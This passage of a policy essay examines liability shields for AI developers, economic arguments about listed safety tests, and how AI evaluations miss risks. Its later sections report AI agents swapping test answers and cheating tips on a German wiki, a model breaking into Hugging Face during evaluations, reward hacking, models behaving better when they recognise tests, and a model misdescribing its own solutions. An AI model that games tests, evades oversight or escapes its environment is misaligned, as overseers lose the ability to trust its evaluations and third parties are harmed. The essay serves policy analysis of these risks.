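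The framework can even add to the developer's liability. Large developers must follow what they publish, and in California each violation can bring a civil penalty of up to $1 million. A company that promises to monitor its model and then doesn't may therefore be sued by the attorney general as well as the family. This gives companies a reason to promise little beyond what the statute requires.

### Immunity in exchange for certification: SB 813

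Another Californian bill, SB 813, would have given developers much more protection. Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025 with the backing of Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent oversight of AI. Under the bill, the attorney general would designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to set safety standards and certify AI models that met them. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would receive protection in lawsuits for personal injury or property damage. The strength of that protection varied between drafts, from an affirmative defence to a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care.

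Each certifying body had to explain how it would deal with certain high-impact risks, including cyber threats, weapons of mass destruction, malign persuasion, and models that act autonomously or copy themselves elsewhere. The certifier could add other risks to this list. But the protection depended on whether the model had a certificate when the injury happened, even if the certifier had not examined the risk that caused it. On that wording, the developer of a certified chatbot could have used its certificate as a defence against a claim about self-starvation even if the certifier had tested only for bioweapons and hacking.

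A rebuttable presumption would have been considerably less harsh on the victim, who could have shown that nobody had tested for eating disorders although researchers had warned about them. An affirmative defence would have left the victim little to argue beyond any exceptions in the statute.

The sponsors' main reason was that a specialist body can revise its standards within months, whereas a legislature can take years to amend a list. Andrew Freedman of Fathom made the same case for a later federal bill in a statement that Capitol Releases reproduces: "Trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work." Because juries are unpredictable and a defence is worth paying for, certification might also have attracted developers who would otherwise have ignored voluntary standards.

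Consumer advocates objected that developers would choose and pay their own certifiers, who might compete by being lenient. The attorney general could withdraw a lax certifier's designation, but probably only after someone had noticed the problem, and people tend to notice unlisted failures late. A shield would also have prevented many of the lawsuits that reveal such failures. These objections seem stronger than the sponsors' case for speed. A certifier can update its standards quickly whether or not its certificate protects anyone from damages, so the argument for flexible standards doesn't by itself justify immunity.

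The legislature did not pass SB 813 in 2025. The idea of private verifiers then reappeared in Congress with a different kind of protection.

### Immunity in exchange for disclosure: the RISE Act

In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act. VentureBeat (2025) called it the first stand-alone bill to combine a conditional liability shield for AI developers with a duty to be transparent about how they train and specify their models.

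The RISE Act would give developers immunity when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses an AI product to serve a client and the product makes an error. In return, the developer would have to publish a model card and the model's specification, and tell professionals about the product's known limitations and failure modes. It would also have to update these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a new failure mode. A developer would lose the immunity if it acted recklessly or committed wilful misconduct.

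The word "known" decides how the bill would treat unlisted failures. Suppose a diagnostic assistant misreads scans of patients who have a rare metal implant, and a hospital patient dies:

- If the developer knew of the problem and left it out of its documentation, it would lose the immunity.
- If a simple test would have revealed the problem but the developer never ran one, it would probably keep the immunity, unless skipping the test was reckless.
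- If nobody could have discovered the problem, the developer would keep the immunity.

In an ordinary negligence case, the developer that skipped the simple test could well lose. The RISE Act would reward a developer for not looking for failures, because it must disclose every failure mode it discovers, while missing one through carelessness carries no penalty. The duty to publish a model card limits this to some extent, since a hospital can see which tests the developer ran and refuse to buy a product with obvious gaps in its testing. But a small clinic may not have anyone who can read a model card that closely.

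Lummis reasoned that professionals already have duties to their clients and can exercise judgement if they know what the tool can and can't do. The patient could still sue the doctor. This works when the doctor can recognise an error, but is much less fair when the failure appears in no documentation, because the doctor had no more warning than the patient. Hamid Ekbia, a professor at Syracuse University, thought the bill shifted too much risk from developers to professionals.

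Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supported the idea with reservations. He pointed out that a company could avoid the transparency duty by accepting ordinary liability, and that 30 days is a long time to wait for an update about a dangerous model.

The RISE Act is narrower than the Illinois bill, which would cover catastrophic harms to anyone. A consumer who takes a chatbot's advice at home is not a learned professional's client, so the RISE Act would not affect that consumer's claim. The Act has not become law. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the new Congress begins in January 2027, and Lummis, its sponsor, will no longer be in the Senate to reintroduce it.

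### The federal bills open in December 2026

Federal proposals have since moved away from protecting developers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills on frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would displace stronger state laws, and the comparison mentions no immunity for developers in any of the bills.

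#### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that they introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill on 23 July.

Neither of the draft's two forms of protection would have given developers a defence to a damages claim. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft would have displaced, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. This would have threatened SB 53 and the RAISE Act. General negligence law doesn't specifically regulate model development, so on that description it would probably have survived. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed,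 but thought its sweeping pre-emption made it harmful on balance.

IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* describes twice-yearly audits by licensed "independent verification organizations", which the draft would also have shielded from liability. A victim could sue the developer but might have no claim against an auditor that missed an obvious danger. Freedman wants verifiers to be "accountable for real-world outcomes", and a liability shield seems unlikely to help with that. Losing a licence holds an auditor accountable but doesn't compensate anyone, and an auditor that can't be sued has less reason to look beyond its checklist.

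Trahan's revised bill no longer displaces stronger state laws, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. Hashim and colleagues consider it the least prescriptive of the three because it contains no binding federal safety standards. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported in October that Trahan's separate proposal on damages, the draft CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm caused by AI agents.

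#### The MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would require federal approval before a developer could release an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the verification.

This approval would probably not defeat a damages claim the way approval of the catheter did in *Riegel*, because the MONITOR Act preserves stronger state laws. A developer would still have good reason to tell a jury that the government had approved its model.

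#### The SAFE AI Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release.

*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, gives the sponsors' reasons. Jacobs objects that companies write their own rules "while their own models break out of test environments". Maloy wants clear rules and outside checks, with room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards.

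The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This provision applies more directly to unlisted failures than any other in these bills. After a surprising failure, a developer usually defends itself by saying that it neither intended nor expected what the model did. Under a rule like this one, the lack of intention would be part of the victim's case. Whether an evaluator had tested for that behaviour would not matter either, unless the final text made passing the tests a defence.

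Suppose a coding agent, told to speed up a company's website, breaks into a competitor's server to use its computing power. The competitor is clearly a third party and the break-in clearly an action, so the competitor might recover its losses without proving that the developer should have foreseen the attack. If the final text covers purely commercial harm, the competitor would not need to show personal injury either.

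The rule may give less protection to people who use a model themselves. A user who follows a chatbot's fatal advice is not obviously a "third party", and a court might hesitate to call advice an action against someone. The whispering caller is a harder case, because the caller has no contract with the provider but is the person the system is supposed to serve. If lawmakers adopt narrow definitions, the new liability would cover runaway agents and leave the chatbot cases to state law.

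The sponsors also have little time. The Commerce Secretary's emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most of the bill's measures would begin only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues regard this delay as the bill's biggest problem. A developer could release several generations of models in that period.

#### Liability as the main subject

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 bill, treats compensation as the subject of the law rather than as something to negotiate in exchange for safety tests. It contains a federal right to sue, separate provisions on the liability of developers and of the businesses that deploy AI, and a title on "unconscionable liability limitations".

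The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains why this part of the law tends to stay vague. It discusses a policy blueprint that proposed liability for severe harms with "no blanket safe harbor", and argues that such liability would give the other obligations consequences. But the blueprint stated this liability only as a principle, without a standard that a court could apply. The same criticism would apply to the SAFE AI Act if its final text left "unintended actions" undefined.

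### The laws and bills compared

| Law or bill | What the developer must follow | Whom the protection works against | Can the other side rebut it? | Harms the framework never addressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio Data Protection Act (in force; data breaches only) | A recognised cybersecurity framework | Private claimants in tort | Only by disputing that the company conformed | Probably protected, if they result from a data breach |
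| Texas, TRAIGA (in force) | NIST's generative AI profile or an equivalent, plus discovery of the violation through internal review | Attorney general | By disputing compliance or how the company discovered the violation | No protection from damages claims |
| Colorado AI Act of 2024 (replaced before it took effect) | NIST, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent, plus discovery and cure | Attorney general | Yes | No protection from damages claims |
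| California, SB 53 (in force) | The developer's own published framework for catastrophic risk | Nobody, apart from an equivalence rule for incident reports | Not applicable | No protection |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Much the same as SB 53 | Nobody, as regards damages | Not applicable | No protection |
| California, SB 813 (not passed in 2025) | A private certifier's standards | Private claimants | Depended on the draft | Protected if the model had a certificate, subject to any rebuttal |
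| Federal RISE Act (not passed) | Disclosure of the model's specification and known failure modes | Clients of professionals who use the product | By showing recklessness, wilful misconduct or inadequate disclosure | Protected while the developer doesn't know of them |
| Federal FRONTIER Act (bill) | Evaluations, without binding federal safety standards | No immunity for developers reported; the June draft shielded auditors | Not applicable | Left mainly to state law |
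| Federal MONITOR Act (bill) | Federal approval before release | No immunity reported | Not applicable | Left mainly to state law |
| Federal SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Federal safety standards and government testing | No immunity reported | Not applicable | Developer liable for unintended actions against third parties |

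## Judging whether listed tests draw effort away from unlisted risks

A safe harbour affects whether victims receive compensation, and may also influence which risks developers work on before anyone is hurt. If passing the listed tests ends a developer's liability, the developer has a strong reason to spend money on those tests and little reason to look for other risks.

No study has measured this effect on AI developers. The bills that would give them a full shield have not become law. Developers also tend to sell the same model everywhere, so researchers would struggle to find a shielded group to compare with an unshielded one. The evidence comes instead from economic theory, other industries and research on how well AI safety tests work.

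### Rewarding only the work that is easy to measure

Critics of paying teachers according to their pupils' scores in basic skills expect teachers to drop whatever the exam leaves out, such as creative thinking and good writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom turned this objection into a general model of pay in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991).

In their model, a worker divides effort among several tasks. The employer can't see the effort and has only imperfect measures of the results, and for some tasks may have none. The main version assumes that how burdensome the work is depends only on total effort, not on how the worker divides it. Raising the pay for one task therefore draws some attention away from the others, so an employer should reward a measurable task less strongly if it competes with one that is hard to measure. In some cases a fixed wage is best, even when the employer can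 measure part of the work well.

For an AI developer, passing the listed tests is easier to measure than searching for unlisted risks. Liability gives only a crude incentive to search, because a developer may not learn how well it searched until a lawsuit years later. A compliance shield makes passing the listed tests more valuable and removes the penalty for neglecting everything else. By Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning, a full shield is most harmful where unlisted risks are hard to measure, as they usually are in AI.

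Listed tests draw effort away from unlisted risks only if the two kinds of work compete for the same resources. They probably compete for experienced safety researchers and for the last few weeks before a launch. But if a company can run the listed tests automatically overnight, those tests take little away from other work. Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A developer could do the same by having one team run the required tests and another look for unlisted risks.

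### Why economists combine rules with liability

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, asks how much care a party will take under each system. Let x be its spending on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h the harm an accident would do. The best level of care for society minimises

x + p(x)h.

A party facing liability pays only if somebody sues, which happens with probability q, and can't pay more than its assets, y. It therefore minimises

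x + p(x) × q × min(h, y).

A party takes too little care if its victims might not sue or if the harm could exceed its assets. Even so, parties that create greater risks generally take more care, because they know their own risks.

In Shavell's model, the regulator doesn't know how risky each party is, so it sets one standard for everybody, suited to a party of average risk. As a result, the most dangerous parties take too little care and the safest take too much. When regulation and liability apply together, each party takes the care the standard requires, or more if its own liability makes that worthwhile. Shavell finds that this combination is usually best, and that it allows the regulator to set a lower standard than it would need without liability.

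A compliance shield sets q to zero for every developer that meets the standard, which undoes the combination. Developers then have no legal reason to exceed the standard, and the change matters most for those with the most dangerous models. The result is even worse if legislators wrote a light standard because they expected the courts to handle the remaining risks.

Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson reached a similar conclusion in a 1990 article, *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*. When firms are uncertain what a court will consider negligent, they can take too little care or too much. A regulatory minimum can correct for too little care, and they too would set it lower than if regulation were used without liability.

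Shavell's model offers some support for shielding developers from liability. If victims hardly ever sue, or if the firm has few assets, liability adds nothing to the standard, so removing it does no harm. But this result assumes the standard covers the risk. When a risk is unlisted and the developer is also hard to sue, neither the standard nor liability gives the developer a reason to take care.

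The model also contains an argument for lists. In an extension, the regulator knows something about the danger that the parties don't. If the parties underestimate the danger, liability alone produces even less care than before, and a standard can correct the mistake. A list could do the same by naming a risk that most developers have overlooked.

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, gives four factors for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether victims will sue, and administrative costs. The first favours liability for AI, since a developer usually knows its own model better than a legislature does. The second and third may favour regulation, especially for small developers and for harms that victims can't easily trace to a model.

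### A worked example

Suppose an AI system has a 10% chance of causing an unlisted failure that would do $600 million of harm. The expected harm is $60 million. The developer could spend $10 million on a safeguard that halves the chance of failure, which would reduce the expected harm by $30 million. Society would gain $20 million overall.

Whether the developer buys the safeguard depends on how much of the harm it expects to pay for.

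| Developer | Expected saving from the safeguard | Buys it? | Cost to society, including any safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully liable and able to pay | $30 million | Yes | $40 million |
| Shielded by compliance with a list | Nothing | No | $60 million |
| Liable, but with assets of only $150 million | $7.5 million | No | $60 million |

The shield costs society a net $20 million here. But removing it would not help if the developer could pay only a quarter of the damages, as in the last row. That developer would have to spend $10 million to save $7.5 million, so it leaves the safeguard out. The same happens if a rich developer expects only a quarter of its victims to sue successfully. In this example, the safeguard is worth buying only if the developer expects to bear at least a third of the harm.

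Whether a weaker form of protection changes the developer's decision therefore depends on how much victims already recover. Suppose they recover 40% of their losses on average. The safeguard then saves the developer $12 million, so the developer buys it. If a new presumption in favour of compliant developers cuts those recoveries by a quarter, to 30%, the saving falls to $9 million and the developer stops buying it. If victims had initially recovered all their losses, the developer would still buy the safeguard under the same presumption.

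The figures are based on the developer having to pay whether or not it was careful. In a negligence claim, a developer that had bought the safeguard might owe nothing for the accidents that still happened. The developer with $150 million would then expect to pay $15 million in damages without the safeguard and nothing with it, so buying it would make sense. This incentive exists only if the court would agree that reasonable care required the safeguard and would not demand proof that it would have prevented the particular accident. When no list mentions the failure, the developer may well doubt that either condition would be met.

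### Crash tests on one side of the car

The best evidence from another industry comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. In 2012 it introduced a "small overlap" test to replicate crashes where only the front corner of a car hits another vehicle, a tree or a pole. In the test, a quarter of the car's width, on the driver's side, hits a barrier at 40 miles per hour. By 2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those had earned the top rating, "good", after the changes.

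IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports tests of seven small SUVs, all with a good rating on the driver's side. When engineers moved the barrier to the passenger's side, only one performed well enough for a good rating. Three would have been rated acceptable, two marginal and one poor.

The 2015 Toyota RAV4 did worst in the passenger-side test. Its structure intruded up to 13 inches further than in the driver-side test, and a door came open, which could let a passenger be thrown out of the car. The difference was 10 inches in the Nissan Rogue. These were the only two vehicles whose left and right sides looked different once the engineers had removed the bumper covers. Two others looked symmetrical but had much more intrusion on the passenger's side. IIHS thinks their makers had probably strengthened only the driver's side, perhaps with thicker metal.

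A small check in the study supports this explanation. Engineers also ran an older test, with a 40% overlap, on the passenger's side of the RAV4 and the Honda CR-V, and both vehicles did about as well as on the driver's side. Countries that drive on the left run that older test with the barrier on the other side, so a car designed for the world market has to do well on both. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test, and at that time it tested only one side.

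The study has limits besides its sample of seven. Cars are never perfectly symmetrical, and the parts that hold the steering wheel and pedals may brace the driver's side. Three of the seven vehicles had fairly similar structural results on both sides. IIHS had also encouraged manufacturers to begin with the driver's side if this let them improve more vehicles quickly, which was a reasonable priority because every car on the road has a driver and many have no passenger.

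More importantly, the study does not show how well these cars protected passengers before 2012. The passenger's side may have become weaker as engineers concentrated on the driver, or it may have stayed the same. The results are therefore good evidence that manufacturers neglected an untested risk, but not that the test drew effort away from it.

A good IIHS rating gives a carmaker no immunity, and an injured passenger could sue throughout this period, yet the gap still appeared. Neglect can therefore occur without a legal shield. The threat of lawsuits may be too weak to prevent it, as with the developer that can pay only a quarter of the damages.

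An older disaster shows how dangerous a missing test can be. In 1937 an American drug company sold a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, mainly for children with strep throat. *Certified Safe* (2024) reports that the company's laboratory cleared the drug after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance. Nobody tested it for toxicity until doctors reported deaths, and more than 100 people died. The drug contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, so the failure was **discoverable but not looked for**. But no law then required a safety test, and there is no sign that checking flavour took effort away from safety testing.

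Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, rather than just banning that one solvent. *Certified Safe* proposes a similar approval system for frontier AI and names writing a comprehensive list of requirements as one of five major difficulties with this approach.

### Gaming a test that exists

A company can neglect a risk by doing little about it, or game a test by working hard to improve the result without making the product correspondingly better. A teacher who skips creative writing is neglecting part of the job. An example of gaming is the teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving pupils the answers to a statewide test.

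Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known industrial case. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that detected official emissions tests from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and engine running time. The software ran the pollution controls fully only during tests, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by driving two Volkswagens on the road with portable measuring equipment.

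The Volkswagen case is evidence that passing a listed test may prove little even about the hazard the test covers. It is not evidence about unlisted risks, because nitrogen oxides were on the regulator's list. A regulator can reduce neglect by testing more things, such as the other side of the car, but more laboratory tests would not have stopped Volkswagen, because the software could have recognised those too. The regulator needed to measure the cars in normal use.

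An AI developer that trained its model on the published questions of a required safety test would be gaming the test. A court is likely to treat that as deception, and a safe harbour with an exception for wilful misconduct would probably not protect the developer. The exception would not help someone harmed because a developer neglected a risk, for example by never checking whether its model gives dangerous advice about dieting, since neglect is rarely wilful.

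### Whether AI safety tests measure safety

A developer can also pass some safety tests without gaming them or doing any safety work. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues examined whether safety benchmarks, standard sets of test questions, measure anything other than general ability. They gave each of dozens of language models one capability score, which combined its results on ordinary benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge. They then compared these scores with the models' results on safety benchmarks.

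More capable models did better on many of the safety benchmarks, including a popular test of truthfulness. Scores on tests of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, were much less closely correlated with general capability.

An improvement in a benchmark score can be real even when scores correlate highly with general capability, since a more capable model may well repeat fewer common misconceptions. But the developer would have made that improvement anyway to sell a better product. If a law offered protection from lawsuits in return for a high score on such a benchmark, the public would give up something valuable and get no extra safety work. A drafter can check for this problem before listing a benchmark by comparing the scores of models known to differ in capability.

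### What AI evaluations leave uncovered

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI argue in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that the usual evaluations before release cover too few situations, use unrepresentative prompts and are easy for a model to recognise as tests. Developers may therefore find out about a new kind of misbehaviour only after release.

Their alternative starts with real conversations between users and an earlier model, with identifying details removed. The researchers cut each conversation off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit then searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers add these to their list, estimate how often each kind will occur, and check the estimates after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5-series models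 between August 2025 and March 2026.

The simulation predicted changes much better than OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a test set made from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. In 13 cases, a type of forbidden content became more or less common by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, while Challenging Prompts did so in seven, barely better than chance. The researchers also found that an audit using their method would have revealed "calculator hacking" before the release of GPT-5.1. This was a new way for a model to earn rewards in training without doing what its developers wanted.

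The method can still underestimate failures. It predicted that calculator hacking would occur in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the true figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Overall, its estimates for that model were no better than assuming that nothing would change. It examines one reply at a time, so it is poorly suited to harms that build up over months of conversation. Williams and colleagues put the lower limit for reliably detecting a new misbehaviour at about three in 100,000 replies. In a service that sends 100 million replies a day, a failure just below that limit could occur nearly 3,000 times.

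A court may care most that developers can look for unlisted failures. A developer with an earlier model in use already has the conversations it needs. A developer without them can use public chat collections, which gave weaker but still informative predictions. Such methods further weaken the development-risk defence for failures that appear in ordinary use.

Gaps also appear in the lists that companies write for their users. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* divided company policies into 13 sets. More than ten sets covered each main type of cybersecurity attack, but only six explicitly discussed the unsafe operation of autonomous systems. Two years later, the European Commission's main concerns included AI agents that broke out of their test environments. The company policies restrict what users may do with a model, so a missing entry does not prove that the company failed to test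 for the risk. The missing sycophancy evaluation for OpenAI's GPT-4o update is closer to direct evidence.

None of this research shows why a gap exists. A developer may have left out a test because the required ones used up its time, because it didn't think of the risk, or because nobody knew how to measure it. A shorter list of required tests would have helped only in the first case.

### Models that recognise a test

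A test result can also mislead because the model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. Volkswagen's engineers programmed their software to do this, but a language model can learn to do it in training without anyone intending it.

Signs of this awareness are now common. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that a model it had tested before release often considered that it might be in a test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) treats this as part of a wider decline in how well people can oversee AI systems. In the technical report behind that article, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that some properties that oversight depends on are weakening faster than they had expected. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that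 test awareness in Chinese models rose within months from almost nothing to nearly the American level.

It is less clear how much this awareness changes what models do. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use. In these long tasks, an AI agent met a warning, a restriction or some other obstacle. All six models behaved worse in the evaluations than in real use. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. Correct and incorrect information about this had opposite effects.

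*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a smaller experiment in which a model did respond to simply being told that it was in a test. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a tempting but forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts at a task, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%.

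Fable 5.2 took few of the shortcuts in most of peralice's other test environments, but it still gave false descriptions of its own solutions and exploited weak grading about as often as another recent Claude model. If that is right, most of the improvement was in behaviour that such tests make easy to recognise. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The comparison with and without the extra line used only one environment.

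Developers' own reports don't settle the matter. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, evidence from inside the model suggested that it treated the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5 was 32% (cheema, 2026). In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates whether the effect makes the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

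For a law based on listed tests, the findings on test objectives may matter most. A listed test has a published purpose, which a model may learn from its training data. The model could then behave better in the test than in use, while an unfamiliar test might make it look worse than it is. A pass is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a legislator might assume, even for a listed risk. But a model's awareness of tests is not evidence that developers have moved staff or money away from unlisted risks.

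### Evidence that lists help

Lists can improve safety for the risks they name, and adding a neglected risk can bring quick improvement. In 2017 IIHS began rating cars on the passenger's side as well. The new test was almost the same as the old one, except for a second dummy and the barrier being on the other side. According to The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017), none of the midsize cars in an early round had a poor or marginal structure.

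By 2018 a car needed a good or acceptable passenger-side rating to win the institute's highest award. In April, FenderBender (2018) reported that five of seven newly rated small SUVs had earned a good rating, compared with one of seven in the 2016 study. The vehicles in the two groups were not the same, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that manufacturers could fix the problem within about two years once somebody measured it.

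After incidents with a model that worked on long tasks, OpenAI paused the model's internal use and turned the failures it had observed into new tests. OpenAI says that improving performance on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use. This is the company's account of its own work, but it is evidence against the view that developers only learn to pass tests. The improvement may have carried over because the tests came from failures in actual use.

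A list can also save developers effort that they can use elsewhere. If every company has to design its own test for help with biological weapons, each spends expert time on the same problem, and a shared test would free some of that time. The simulation that Williams and colleagues describe suggests that measuring known failures and searching for new ones can even support each other, because both use the same sample of conversations. There is little evidence on whether companies use the time they save to search for new risks or to release their next model sooner.

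Aviation is a more ambitious example. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies each type of aircraft against detailed requirements. It can write special conditions for a new design feature that existing rules do not adequately cover, so the list can grow before the aircraft carries passengers. *Certified Safe* credits this system with remarkable success, counting only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024, with more than ten million flights a year.

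Pilot training, air traffic control and accident investigation contributed to that record, along with certification. The record also leaves out two crashes abroad, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. Both involved the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified. In January 2025, 67 people died when a passenger jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington.

These benefits did not require a legal shield. Aircraft makers certify their planes because they can't sell them otherwise, and crash victims' families can still sue. Carmakers redesigned 97 vehicles to do well in a test that no law required, largely because buyers could see the ratings. AI developers may have less reason to take part in a voluntary scheme, since few customers compare chatbots by their safety results. A legislator could address that by publishing the results or making the tests compulsory, without taking away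 a victim's right to sue over something the tests never covered.

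## Three failures taken through the checks

The checks can give different answers about the same failure. A regulator may have no power over an event for which the developer could still lose a lawsuit, and sometimes the reverse is true. Two real failures and an invented one illustrate this. An answer is *settled* if the wording of a law or a court ruling decides it, and a *reading* if it is an interpretation that no court has confirmed.

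### OpenAI's agents on a German wiki

DseWiki is a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. It had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). In May 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI began using it as a message board, where they swapped answers to test questions and tips for cheating on the tasks OpenAI had set them. They kept posting in June after the site's moderator started deleting pages. Researchers counted more than 15,000 edits, while AFP's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026) reports about 18,000 messages.

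The public learned of this from outsiders. Seetharaman and Satter report in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that a group including the head of Nightingale, an AI safety non-profit, found the messages in late August while looking for signs of unauthorised agents online. The group published its findings on 4 September. Two people familiar with the matter said OpenAI officials had known for weeks.

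OpenAI confirmed the incident a day later but did not say when it found out, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. The company classified it as misalignment, meaning an AI system had failed to follow human intentions, and said the industry had no standard for disclosing such events.

On 7 September the European Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that OpenAI had sent an incident report and said the Commission was looking into it. He added that there had been "many losses of control recently". The Commission would not say when the report arrived. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) points out that the Commission also didn't name the article of the AI Act under which OpenAI had filed it.

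#### Whether it was a serious incident

The wiki incident probably did not meet the Act's definition, which depends on a short list of outcomes. Hennis, a compliance consultant, went through these outcomes in an earlier article, *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*. Nobody died, no critical infrastructure failed, and no published account describes a breach of fundamental-rights obligations. The remaining outcome is serious harm to property, and a disused wiki full of unwanted posts falls well short of that. The site's owner compared the experience to an old-fashioned attack by internet trolls, according to Euractiv's *Quand les agents d'OpenAI prennent le contrôle de votre site web*.

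The researchers also found attempts to tamper with the site itself, which Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London considered attempted hacking. OpenAI disputes this. The Code of Practice sets a five-day reporting deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, but a failed attempt on a dormant site would hardly qualify.

OpenAI's report doesn't prove that the incident was serious. Under the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, so a company in doubt risks little by filing. But OpenAI sent no formal report about another incident that May, in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) says the Act required a report, while Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must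 be. OpenAI's different handling of the two incidents suggests that the definition of a serious incident gives companies little guidance in borderline cases.

#### Whether loss of control was on a list

Loss of control is one of the Code's four specified risks, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also names it. So although the wiki incident was not on the list of outcomes a provider must report, the hazard behind it was on the list of risks a signatory must assess. OpenAI could not tell a regulator that it had no reason to consider agents acting against its wishes.

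It is less clear whether OpenAI lost control. The researchers found that the posting stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI viewed the site, which suggests that the company could stop the agents once it noticed them. If so, the incident was a warning sign or a near miss, which a signatory must consider but need not report.

Signing the Code doesn't show that OpenAI managed this risk well. Hennis notes that the Code suggests monitoring public forums for patterns of use after a model's release. Such monitoring might have found thousands of posts on a wiki, where about half of the agents' accounts had names suggesting a link to OpenAI. But a company watching how customers use its released models might not have looked for its own test agents.

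#### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

The same uncertainty affects a much more serious incident. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems, and OpenAI took responsibility five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* says the breach happened during cybersecurity evaluations of several models. A research model that OpenAI used only internally was mainly responsible.

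Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks the intrusion probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. Article 2(8) excludes testing before a model reaches the market, and he reads Article 55's duty to report serious incidents as applying only to models already on the market. Digital SME's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* replies that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a released product available in Europe.

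The Commission takes a broader view. It told Soares that providers' duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told her there was no clear consensus, because the Act is product legislation built around "placing on the market" and "putting into service".

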